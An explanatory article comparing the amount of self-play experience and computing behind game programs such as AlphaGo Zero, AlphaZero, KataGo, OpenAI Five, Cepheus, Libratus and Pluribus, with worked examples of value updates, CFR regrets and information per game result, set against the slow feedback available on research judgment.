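# How much simulated play trained OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and superhuman poker bots, and how it compares with the feedback available on research judgment

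## How programs learn games from simulated play, and how that experience is counted

In self-play, a game-playing program trains by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for how they turned out, and adjusts. Willamette University's course notes, *Reinforcement Learning*, describe this feedback as "only evaluative, not instructive", meaning that the program finds out how well it did but has to work out the right move itself.

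Self-play has produced superhuman programs for Go, chess and poker. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Around the same time DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level at StarCraft II, a real-time war game. These programs practised far more than any person could in a lifetime, mostly in simulation. The amount of practice has since become a yardstick for asking whether a person or a model could learn to judge research ideas from ideas whose results are already known.

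### The recipe

A program's policy chooses its next action. In each position, the policy assigns a probability to every available action, and the program draws one according to those probabilities. At the start of training, the probabilities are more or less random. Two copies of the program play a game to the end, and the rules determine the result. A second part of the program, the value function, learns to estimate the eventual result from each position. Training moves these estimates closer to the actual results. It also adjusts the policy using the result minus the estimate, which researchers call the "advantage". An action becomes more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

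An invented example shows the size of the steps. Take a position that the value function rates at 0.5, meaning an even chance of winning. The policy gives two moves a probability of 0.50 each, the program picks the first, and it goes on to win, which counts as 1. The result beat the estimate by 0.5. If training moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result, the new value is

0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55.

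The policy has a score for each move, and the scores are converted to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With a step size of 0.4, the usual update raises the chosen move's score by 0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.1 and lowers the other move's score by the same amount. The chosen move's probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. A loss would have reversed both score changes, and the chosen move's probability would have fallen to about 0.45.

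Suppose the program reaches that position many times and wins from it seven times in ten. The estimate rises to about 0.7 and stays near there, because each win then raises it by 0.03 and each loss lowers it by 0.07, so seven wins and three losses cancel out. A win from a position already estimated at 0.95 changes almost nothing. The value function is there to keep the program from crediting a move for winning a game it was already likely to win.

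However, one game gives very little information about any one move. A win makes the program more likely to repeat nearly everything the winner did, including the blunders. Only the average over many games separates the good moves from the bad ones. The value function lets the program credit a move before the game ends, for example when the estimate jumps from 0.5 to 0.6 right after it. OpenAI Five relied on this heavily. A single training game could take up to two hours, so the machines sent off their data after every 256 timesteps (a timestep is one observation and one action), or about 34 seconds of play. Berner and colleagues also added rewards for events during the game, such as gathering resources, and found them important for successful training.

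AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, follows a different version of the recipe. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used one neural network that puts out both the move probabilities **p** and the value *v*. They scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1, so an even position sits at 0, not 0.5. Before each move the program also searches ahead through possible continuations and comes away with a second, usually better, set of move probabilities, **π**. Training then minimises

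*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²,

where *z* is the final result. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises a policy that disagrees with the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. So the policy does not learn from wins and losses directly. It learns to imitate its own search, and every position in the game supplies a target covering all the moves available there.

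Self-play also gives a program an opponent that is always about as strong as it is, from the first random games to the last superhuman ones. However, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe games in which strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In such games, a program that plays only its latest version may keep cycling through the same strategies. OpenAI Five played its current policy in 80% of training games and older policies in the other 20%.

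### Hidden information and long games

In a game of perfect information, every player sees the whole state of the game. Go is the standard example, since all the stones are visible. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires players to move one at a time and know the full history of moves. In a game of imperfect information, some of the state is hidden from some players. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Texas Hold'em poker, where each player holds private cards.

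Hidden cards complicate the value function. A player with two kings sees the same table whether the opponent holds two aces or nothing, so the estimate has to average over all the hands the opponent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. Those likelihoods depend on how the opponent plays. A large bet is stronger evidence of a good hand from someone who never bluffs than from someone who bluffs often, so the value of a position can change even when the cards stay the same. Dota 2 and StarCraft II also hide information, since a player sees only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings.

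The horizon is the number of decisions, or the amount of time, between an action and the result used to judge it. Dota 2 has a very long horizon. A game runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, which comes to 20,250 timesteps (calculated). Berner and colleagues round this to 20,000. They estimate 80 moves for a game of chess and 150 for a game of Go.

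They also use the word for a setting in the training itself. A reward that arrives *k* timesteps after an action counts for γᵏ of its full worth, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and the horizon is

*H* = *T* / (1 − γ),

with *T* the game time per timestep, 0.133 seconds. With γ at about 0.9993, *H* is about three minutes, and a reward three minutes away counts for roughly 37% of one that arrives now (calculated). A kill or a destroyed building within that window can shape the policy. A victory 40 minutes off barely registers, except through the value function, which carries news of it backwards from position to position.

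### Units of experience

The projects report their experience in different units. A count of games is the easiest to understand. Timesteps count the decisions the program made. Simulated years measure play on the game's own clock, regardless of how fast the computers ran it. OpenAI's machines, for example, ran Dota 2 at about half normal speed because they could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once.

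Which of two programs has more experience can depend on which of these units is used. One simulated year of Dota 2, at 45 minutes a game, holds about 11,700 games and 237 million timesteps (calculated). A Go program that has played a million games has played about 85 times as many games as that, but has made fewer decisions, 150 million against 237 million (calculated).

| Game | Decisions in one game (published by Berner and colleagues) | Games needed for 237 million decisions (calculated) |
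|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80 | 3.0 million |
| Go | 150 | 1.6 million |
| Dota 2 | about 20,000 | 11,700 |

The number of decisions in a game also depends on what counts as one decision. OpenAI Five ran a separate copy of its policy for each of the five heroes, so one Dota 2 game contains either 20,000 timesteps or 100,000 individual choices per team (calculated). Simulated years mean little for Go, because a move has no fixed duration.

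The remaining two units measure computing, not play. A core hour is one processor core running for one hour. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Converting between them requires assuming a speed for the core. At 10 billion operations a second, a petaflop/s-day equals 2.4 million core hours; at 100 billion, it equals 240,000 (both figures are calculated from assumed speeds). This tenfold difference affects any comparison of OpenAI Five with poker programs, whose makers tend to report core hours.

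Unlike a count of games, a measure of computing includes the positions a program examines in its search but never plays. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second in its chess matches. But computing is a poor guide to skill. OpenAI trained a second Dota 2 program, Rerun, with about a fifth of OpenAI Five's computing, and Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. OpenAI Five used more computing because it trained through ten months of changes to the game, the network and the training settings, while Rerun started after those changes were finished.

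### At most one bit per result

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a program wins with probability *p*, then the news of whether it won carries, on average,

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *p* = 0.5. At a 90% win rate it is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08 (calculated). Draws raise the maximum to 1.58 bits, when all three results are equally likely (calculated). The formula does not depend on the length of the game, so the result provides at most one bit for both a 150-move game of Go and a 20,000-timestep game of Dota 2. The result alone therefore provides less than a hundredth as much information per decision in Dota 2 as in Go (calculated).

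The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the formula in *Bits per sample* to explain why self-play has worked so well. Against an equal opponent, the program wins about half its games, which is the rate at which each result carries the most information. A beginner who only played a champion would lose every time and learn almost nothing from the score.

Toby Ord applies the same count to language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model that writes a million tokens (word fragments) before learning whether it passed gets at most one bit of information for all of them. Ord notes that this is a maximum, that the model may learn less, and that some bits are more useful than others. Partial scores can raise the maximum, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. OpenAI Five's extra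 rewards and AlphaZero's search targets both provide information beyond a game's result, so the one-bit limit applies only to the result.

### Why anyone compares games with research

Research judgment is the ability to tell in advance which research ideas will turn out well. It looks much like a value function, with the idea as the position and the finished project as the result. A researcher who gave an idea a 50% chance of working and then saw it work should rate similar ideas slightly higher. If the comparison holds, judgment is a prediction that someone could train from graded outcomes, meaning decisions or attempts whose results are known.

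Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, argues in *My Research Process* that talent matters but "research taste" is mostly learned, though many researchers speak of it as innate. He compares an untrained intuition to a freshly initialised network that needs plenty of varied, high-quality data. Others have trained models to judge research. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts as the grade in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a language model receives a research goal and two ideas and has to pick the better one.

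People who favour the analogy themselves raise the obvious objection that research outcomes are few and slow. Chris Olah, who works in the same field as Nanda, notes in *Research Taste Exercises* that properly testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. At four a year, a researcher would get feedback on 120 ideas in a thirty-year career (calculated, with both numbers assumed). Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who similarly worries that models trained to run month-long projects would improve slowly, at "one bit of learning per month".

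Nanda says a research project can provide more than one bit of feedback, because a failed project can also show why it failed, and a researcher who wrote down predictions beforehand can check each of them. Patel makes a similar point about an entrepreneur on her second company, who learned a great deal from the first, but very little of it from whether that company succeeded or failed. Nanda also separates kinds of judgment by how quickly feedback arrives. Researchers can find out within minutes or days whether they designed an experiment well, but may wait years to find out whether they chose a good research problem. For the slow kind, he recommends predicting what a mentor will say before asking. This gives quick feedback, but a mentor's verdict is another person's estimate and not a result, so training on it is closer to copying someone else's value function than to playing the game out.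 Published papers do report results, but Nanda calls them a biased dataset because journals favour successes.

Different starting points also complicate the comparison. AlphaZero began with random play and learned everything it knew about chess from its own games. Beren Millidge argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that this is why training from scratch needs so much experience, and why a language model already trained on much of the internet can improve sharply on a task within a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. He accepts the one-bit count but argues that the bit is all signal, because it concerns only success at the task, and that a learner that already knows most of what it needs can get by on few such bits. By the same argument, the number of games a program needed from zero overstates what an experienced researcher or a pretrained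 language model would need. Millidge adds that the new skill must be close to what the learner can already do, and nobody has measured how close good research judgment is.

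## Go and chess: millions of games with nothing hidden

In backgammon, chess, shogi and Go, both players can see the whole position, although backgammon adds dice. Programs have learned all four through self-play, and the number of games they played is the baseline for comparison with poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2. The published counts range from 200,000 games for an early backgammon network to 140 million for AlphaZero's longer Go run.

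### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro of IBM built in the early 1990s, had a value function but no separate policy. On each turn it rated the position each legal move would lead to and played the move with the best rating. Training moved each rating towards the rating one turn later, and the last rating towards the result of the game. Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that a network given only the positions of the checkers reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games.

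Later versions of TD-Gammon also received features that experts consider important, such as the strength of a blockade. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. According to MIT lecture notes titled *TD-Gammon*, the program trained on 1.5 million games to become about equal to the best human player. Tech Monitor reported that Tesauro ran the program on an IBM RS/6000 workstation.

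Backgammon games between people last 50 to 60 turns. At 55 turns per game, 200,000 games contain 11 million turns and 1.5 million games contain 83 million (calculated). The true figures are higher, because games between untrained networks often lasted hundreds or even thousands of turns. Each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so the 200,000-game network rated about 220 million positions to choose its moves (calculated).

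### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo Lee, which had learned partly from human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and started from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two training runs. The first took three days and 4.9 million games, and the resulting program beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The second used a network twice as deep and took 40 days and 29 million games. That program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

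At an assumed five games a day for 50 years, a person would finish about 91,000 games, so the three-day run equals about 54 such lifetimes of play. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, estimates that the three-day run contained about eight years of thinking time, which implies roughly thousandfold parallelism. Training the network on those games took another 64 GPU workers and 19 CPU servers.

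AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to play the games, and 64 newer TPUs to train the network. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 24 million of shogi in twelve. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after about four hours, and Elmo, the shogi champion, after about two. If the games came at a steady rate, it needed about 19 million games of chess and 4 million of shogi to pass them (calculated).

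The Go figures differ between the two versions of the AlphaZero paper. The 2017 preprint gives 21 million games in 34 hours, with 64 training TPUs. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2018, gives 13 days and 16 training TPUs. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, compared the two papers' tables, found 140 million games in the later one, and asked whether the difference was a typo.

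The 2018 figures probably come from a second run. Both papers give 0.2 seconds per move. If each of the 5,000 TPUs played one game at a time, the 2017 figures imply 146 moves a game and the 2018 figures imply 201 (calculated), both reasonable lengths for a game of Go. The learning curves also differ, with AlphaZero overtaking AlphaGo Lee after 165,000 training updates in the preprint and 74,000 in the *Science* paper. At a steady rate, that is about 5 million games in the preprint and 15 million in the *Science* paper (calculated). The preprint run therefore passed the same opponent with a third of the games but more than twice as many updates, so the number of games needed to reach a given level in Go can vary even for one program.

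### The positions that never reached the board

The search that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero run before each move consists of hundreds of simulations. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average rating of the positions that earlier simulations found after that move, *P* is the policy's probability for it, *N* is the number of simulations through the current position, *n* is the number of those simulations that tried the move, and *c* is a constant. With *c* at 1.1 and *N* at 100, an untried move with *P* = 0.2 gets a bonus of 2.2, while an equally probable move that has been tried nine times gets 0.22. The search therefore spreads out at first and then concentrates on moves that keep getting good ratings.

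When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates its value, and that estimate updates *Q* for every move that led there. The number of simulations through each move then determines the search probabilities **π**, which the policy learns to imitate. If 800 of 1,600 simulations went through one move, its probability is 0.5.

Since each simulation ends by examining one position, the total is games × moves per game × simulations per move. For AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, this gives

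4.9 million × 150 × 1,600 ≈ 1.2 trillion positions.

| Run | Games (published) | Simulations per move (published) | Moves per game (estimated) | Positions examined (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 150 | 1.2 trillion |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 | 150 | 7.0 trillion |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 | 80 | 2.8 trillion |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 | 112 | 2.2 trillion |
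| AlphaZero, Go (2017) | 21 million | 800 | 150 | 2.5 trillion |
| AlphaZero, Go (2018) | 140 million | 800 | 150 | 17 trillion |

The game lengths for chess and Go are Berner and colleagues' estimates. The shogi length comes from the published times, again assuming one game per TPU. All the totals are rough. The number of distinct positions is lower, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. But if games lasted 201 moves, the last figure would rise from 17 to 23 trillion.

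The three-day run contains 4.9 million game results, 735 million moves and 1.2 trillion examined positions (the last two figures are calculated). The rules of Go supplied only the results. The network itself rated nearly all the examined positions, so those ratings are estimates rather than graded outcomes, and early in training they were close to worthless. But each later improvement in the network improved the search, which gave the policy better moves to imitate.

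Even after 29 million games, much of AlphaGo Zero's strength depended on searching during the match. Silver and colleagues gave the program trained for 40 days an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. When it played the most probable move under its policy, without any search, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

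### How KataGo cut the cost

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) showed that much of this computing was unnecessary. Wu's program, KataGo, also started from random play. It played 4.2 million games over 19 days of training on at most 28 Nvidia V100 GPUs. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, had used 2,000 V100s for about two weeks. ELF's training took 74 GPU-years, about 50 times KataGo's 1.4, but KataGo won 239 of 400 games against it when both programs searched equally.

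AlphaZero's computing is harder to compare. It used 5,000 TPUs for 13 days, or 178 TPU-years (calculated). Wu gives about 41, which would fit a run of three days. The *Science* paper describes one of these TPUs as roughly similar in speed to a Titan V, a GPU of the V100's generation. If they are treated as equal, KataGo used less than a hundredth of the 178 TPU-years (calculated), without adjusting for any difference in strength.

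KataGo trained on 4.2 million games, close to the 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. It saved compute mainly by using less for each game and learning more from each one.

Wu reduced the computing needed per game in two ways. He began with a small network and enlarged it in stages. By his formula, the first network took about 1/24 as much computing per position as the last (calculated), and KataGo reached full size only after 7.5 days. He also varied the depth of the search. The value function learns from one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games, while the policy needs deep searches to imitate. After the first two days, KataGo searched up to 1,000 positions on a random quarter of its turns and up to 200 on the rest, an average of at most 400 per turn, and it recorded only the deeply searched turns for training. The 241 million recorded positions imply about 230 turns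 a game and at most 390 billion examined positions, a third of the total for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run (calculated).

To learn more from each game, KataGo's network predicted the final score and which player would own each point on the board, as well as the winner. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result shows only that something went wrong somewhere in a couple of hundred moves, but the ownership map shows which corner. A full-sized board has 361 points, so the map can provide far more information than the result's one bit. Wu suggests the same approach wherever an outcome is made up of smaller events that a program can also observe.

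He measured each change by removing it from a run of about two days and estimating how much longer training would take to reach the same strength:

| Change | Speed-up (published by Wu) |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 1.55 |
| Mixing quick and deep searches | 1.37 |
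| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then dropping the bad ones from the policy's target | 1.25 |

These factors multiply to about 9.1. The two changes specific to Go account for a factor of 2.6, and the four general ones for 3.6 (calculated). That leaves a factor of about 5.5 out of the 50 unaccounted for (calculated). Wu thinks that several changes would have helped more in longer runs, and that some of the gap reflects differences in software and infrastructure. The small early networks probably explain part of it too, since these tests did not remove them.

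Knowledge of the game helped in ways that more play could eventually have replaced. One of the Go-specific inputs marks ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners learn early but that AlphaGo Zero understood only late in training. AlphaGo Zero could also use each position as eight training examples, because a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. AlphaZero gave this up so that it could also work for chess and shogi. Its 2018 version won 61% of games against the AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, after playing about 29 times as many games in training (calculated).

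Large runs continued even after training came to need less computing. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo's original training at 513 V100-days and that of its later, stronger networks at over 15,000, about 29 times as much (calculated). The paper also describes programs that were trained specifically to beat KataGo and did, so KataGo still had weaknesses after millions of games against itself. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as its closest practical precedent for training on limited computing, but warns that KataGo's methods may not carry over directly. The best way to divide up the computing can differ between finishing more long games of Go and collecting a larger number of deeply searched chess positions.

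### Why these games suit self-play

The rules of Go and chess are exact and short enough to program completely. AlphaGo Zero could therefore compute the exact position after every move it considered, which is not possible when an opponent holds hidden cards. Simulating a move also takes very little computation, and nearly all the computing goes into running the network that rates moves and positions.

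The results are also certain, although this took some work. Human players often stop a game of Go once they agree on who controls which territory, and their scoring rules can fail if a program stops too soon. Silver and colleagues therefore used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which gives a definite score to any final position, and ended every game by move 722. To save time, they also let AlphaGo Zero resign lost games. As a check, they turned resignation off in 10% of games and set the threshold for resigning so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games it could have won.

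Games are also fairly short. Even in Go, each side makes 75 to 115 moves (calculated from the totals above), so each result depends on only a couple of hundred decisions.

Tesauro thought dice made backgammon easier to learn than chess or Go. The dice forced his network into varied positions and helped every game come to an end. A program without dice might keep replaying the same few lines, so he suggested adding randomness. AlphaGo Zero did this by choosing its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had tried each move, and by adding noise to its policy at the start of each search.

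He was more doubtful about tasks outside games. He wrote that a simulated board can supply practically unlimited experience, but a program learning to trade in financial markets might have only a fixed amount of historical data. He recommended starting with problems where most or all of the environment can be simulated, such as planning a robot's path.

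## Poker bots: why core hours say more than hands played

The best poker programs also learned by playing against themselves, but their makers usually report the amount of computing used rather than the number of hands played. The standard training method evaluates many decisions from a single deal, including decisions that never came up in play, so the amount of experience gained from a hand varies.

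The programs in this section all play Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five public cards follow over four rounds of betting. Players can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. "Heads-up" means two players. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit hold'em players can bet up to all the chips they have.

### Grading the actions nobody took

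The standard method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). After a simulated hand, the program goes back to each of its decisions and works out what the other available actions would have earned. It can play those branches out to the end because it plays every seat and so has access to all the cards and policies. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, cite this as a difference between CFR and the self-play methods behind the Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs. AlphaZero's search also rates moves it does not play, but those ratings are mostly its own network's estimates.

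An action's regret is what it would have earned minus what the current policy earns on average from the same point. CFR adds up each action's regret over all the hands so far. It then chooses action *a* with probability

*p*(*a*) = *R*⁺(*a*) / Σ *R*⁺,

where *R*⁺ is the action's total regret, or zero if the total is negative, and the sum runs over all the available actions. If no action has a positive total, it chooses at random.

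*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) uses Kuhn poker as an illustration, and the game is small enough to work through. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and take one card, and the higher card wins. The first player bets another chip or passes. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a pass, the second player can bet, in which case the first player must call or fold.

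Suppose the program moves first, holding a queen against the opponent's king, and its untrained policy gives every action a probability of 0.5. In this simulation, the opponent calls if the program bets and bets if the program passes.

| Decision | Action | Would have earned | Policy's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | Bet | −2 | −1.75 | −0.25 |
| First move | Pass | −1.5 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
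| After passing and facing a bet | Call | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| After passing and facing a bet | Fold | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The program now always passes with a queen, and folds if the opponent then bets. In the next deal it has the queen and the opponent has the jack. The opponent would fold to a bet but bluff after a pass. Betting would have won 1 chip and calling the bluff would have won 2, but the program passes and folds, losing 1. The regrets are therefore 2 for betting and 3 for calling. Betting has a total regret of 1.75 against 0.25 for passing, so the program will bet its next queen with probability 0.875. Calling has 2.5 against 0.5 for folding, so it will call a bet with probability 0.83.

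Two deals have produced six endings and eight grades. A program that followed only one path through each deal would have produced two results. Comparing the options also removes some of the luck, because the king made every option in the first deal worse, and the regrets record only the differences between options.

The policy swings a lot at first, but its average over all rounds stabilizes. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, this average approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy will not lose in the long run, as long as the players alternate seats.

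The number of grades grows quickly in bigger games. Suppose a program has four options at each of three decisions in a row, and every option except folding leads to the next decision. From one deal, the program then reaches 40 endings and grades 52 actions (calculated). That deal could reasonably count as one hand or as 40. By contrast, a researcher who picks one project out of four usually never finds out how the other three would have gone.

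### Solving the whole game

Cepheus, from the University of Alberta, plays heads-up limit hold'em. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after removing symmetries, such as swapping one suit for another. Bowling and colleagues went through the entire game in each round of training instead of sampling hands. A round took a cluster of 4,800 cores about an hour, and they ran 1,579 rounds in 68.5 days. They put the total at 900 core-years, or 7.9 million core hours (calculated). *Solving Heads-Up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015) gives 4,800 processors for 68 days, which agrees to within 1% (calculated). The run could have been shorter, since it also computed an average policy that turned out to be weaker than the latest one.

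They used a variant called CFR+, in which an action's total regret can never fall below zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time can be played again as soon as it does well. In the Kuhn example, betting's regret of −0.25 would have become 0, and the second deal would have raised it to 2 instead of 1.75.

Poker researchers measure winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind, a forced bet made at the start of the hand. The best possible opponent would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Cepheus. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because nobody could detect so small an edge in a lifetime of play, which they define as 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or 61 million hands (calculated).

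Some of the hand counts reported for Cepheus are also enormous. In the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Bowling says its training was "the equivalent of more than a billion billion hands", with over 4,000 processors each considering more than six billion hands a second. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a computer program took the gambling out of poker* multiplies these figures to get 24 trillion hands a second. Popular Science's *The Computer That Taught Itself To Bluff* gives six billion a second for a run on 4,600 processors, apparently as the total for all of them. Over the whole run, 24 trillion a second comes to 1.4 × 10²⁰ hands and six billion a second comes to 3.6 × 10¹⁶, which differ by a factor of about 4,000 (calculated).

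The higher rate fits the method better. The game has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ possible states, so 1,579 passes cover 5 × 10²⁰ of them, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ if symmetry reduces the states as much as it reduces the decision points (calculated). The program cannot have dealt and played these hands one at a time, because each processor ran at 2.1 billion cycles a second and would have had to finish almost three hands per cycle (calculated). The word "equivalent" in Bowling's statement is therefore important. MacSurfer carried a lower figure, that Cepheus played "trillions of hands against itself". That claim has a primary source behind it, but it is far too low by that source's way of counting, since a billion billion is a million trillion.

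### Learning from situations that nobody played

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so no program can go through all of them even once. DeepStack, also from Alberta, worked out its moves during play by searching a limited distance ahead and using a value function to estimate the value of positions beyond that.

The value of a poker hand depends on what each player is likely to hold, so DeepStack's network takes as input the public cards, the pot size and the probability of each possible private hand for both players. It outputs a value for each of those hands.

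Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) trained *DeepStack*'s main network on 10 million situations from just after the fourth public card. They generated the cards, pots and probabilities at random, then solved each situation with 1,000 rounds of CFR+. This took over 175 core-years, or 1.5 million core hours, which is about nine minutes of one core's time per situation (calculated). To train a second network, they solved another million situations from just after the third public card, using half a GPU-year. The solver used the first network's values for these situations, so the second network learned partly from the first one's estimates.

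Each of these 11 million training examples is a solved poker situation rather than a hand that anyone played, and each contains many results. With four public cards on the table, each player could hold any of 1,128 pairs, so one solved situation provides up to 2,256 values (calculated). A count of hands played would leave out this training data, and even a count of situations wouldn't show that each one took nine minutes of computation.

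Random situations are also wasteful. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) compares the approach to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random, since most of the resulting positions would never occur in a real game. To address this, DeepStack used a hand-designed method to generate more realistic situations and grouped similar hands together.

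### From 25 million core hours to 12,400

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em in January 2017. It first learned a "blueprint", a complete strategy for a simplified version of the game. This version allowed only certain bet sizes and grouped similar hands in the last two betting rounds, which reduced the game from 10¹⁶¹ decision points to 10¹². Libratus learned the blueprint by playing this smaller game against itself, using a form of CFR that samples hands. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* explains that one player explores every action while the other follows its current policy, and the two switch roles after each hand. Skipping most visits to clearly bad actions made the self-play about three times faster.

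The figure of 15 million core hours that circulates for Libratus does not match its makers' own account. Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, give a total of about 25 million:

| Use | Core hours (published) |
|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments and evaluation | 13 million |
| Simplifying the game and learning the blueprint | 6 million |
| Solving situations during play | 3 million |
| Improving the blueprint in response to opponents' bets | 3 million |

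The 6 million core hours are the closest equivalent to the other programs' training compute. The last item was also a kind of learning, but human play guided it. When the professionals chose bet sizes that the blueprint did not cover, Libratus worked out responses to the most useful of those sizes in the background.

Core hours are also ambiguous. Libratus ran on 196 machines with 28 cores each but used only 14 cores on each machine. If all the machines worked on the blueprint throughout, 6 million core hours is 46 days of training if the total includes idle cores and 91 days if it does not (calculated). This twofold uncertainty is small compared with the factor of 4,000 in the hand counts for Cepheus.

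Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which they priced at about $144 on rented cloud machines. Libratus's blueprint had used about 480 times as many core hours and would have cost about $70,000 at the same rate (calculated). Both programs trained on the same supercomputer, so hardware probably explains little of the difference.

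In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate what several of their changes saved. They did not measure each one, because poker results are so noisy that the experiments would have cost too much.

| Change | Saving (published estimate) | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Searching only part of the way to the end of the hand | probably at least 100,000 times | Computing and memory, during play |
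| Giving later rounds of training more weight | about 3 times | Training |
| Skipping bad actions more selectively and cheaply | about 2 times | Training |
| Storing only the betting sequences that come up | more than 2 times | Memory |

Pluribus saves the most computation in the search it runs during a match. Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, which quickly takes too much computation as players are added. Pluribus can stop earlier, but stopping early is risky when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that assumes its opponent will always mix the three moves equally will rate playing rock every time as highly as any other strategy, even though a real opponent would switch to paper. Pluribus therefore lets every player in the search choose among four ways of finishing the hand: the blueprint, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced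 strategy then scores badly, because opponents can usually exploit it with one of the four.

The weighting change reduces the damage from the start of training, when the program plays at random. In ordinary CFR, the first of *T* rounds still has a weight of 1/*T* in the totals. If round *t* instead counts *t* times, the first round's share is

1 / (1 + 2 + … + *T*) = 2 / (*T*(*T* + 1)).

Weighting each round by its number reduces the first round's share of the total weight after 1,000 rounds from 0.1% to 0.0002% (calculated). Pluribus used this weighting for only the first 400 minutes of training, because after that the benefit was too small to justify the extra multiplications.

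The two changes to training together account for a factor of about 6, leaving a factor of about 80 between the two blueprints unexplained (calculated). Much of the rest probably comes from how coarse Pluribus's blueprint was. Libratus sorted hands into 2.5 million groups in the third betting round and 1.25 million in the fourth, while Pluribus used 200 in each. Pluribus could use so few because it followed the blueprint mainly in the first round and, in every later round, ran a search that took little compute to find something better.

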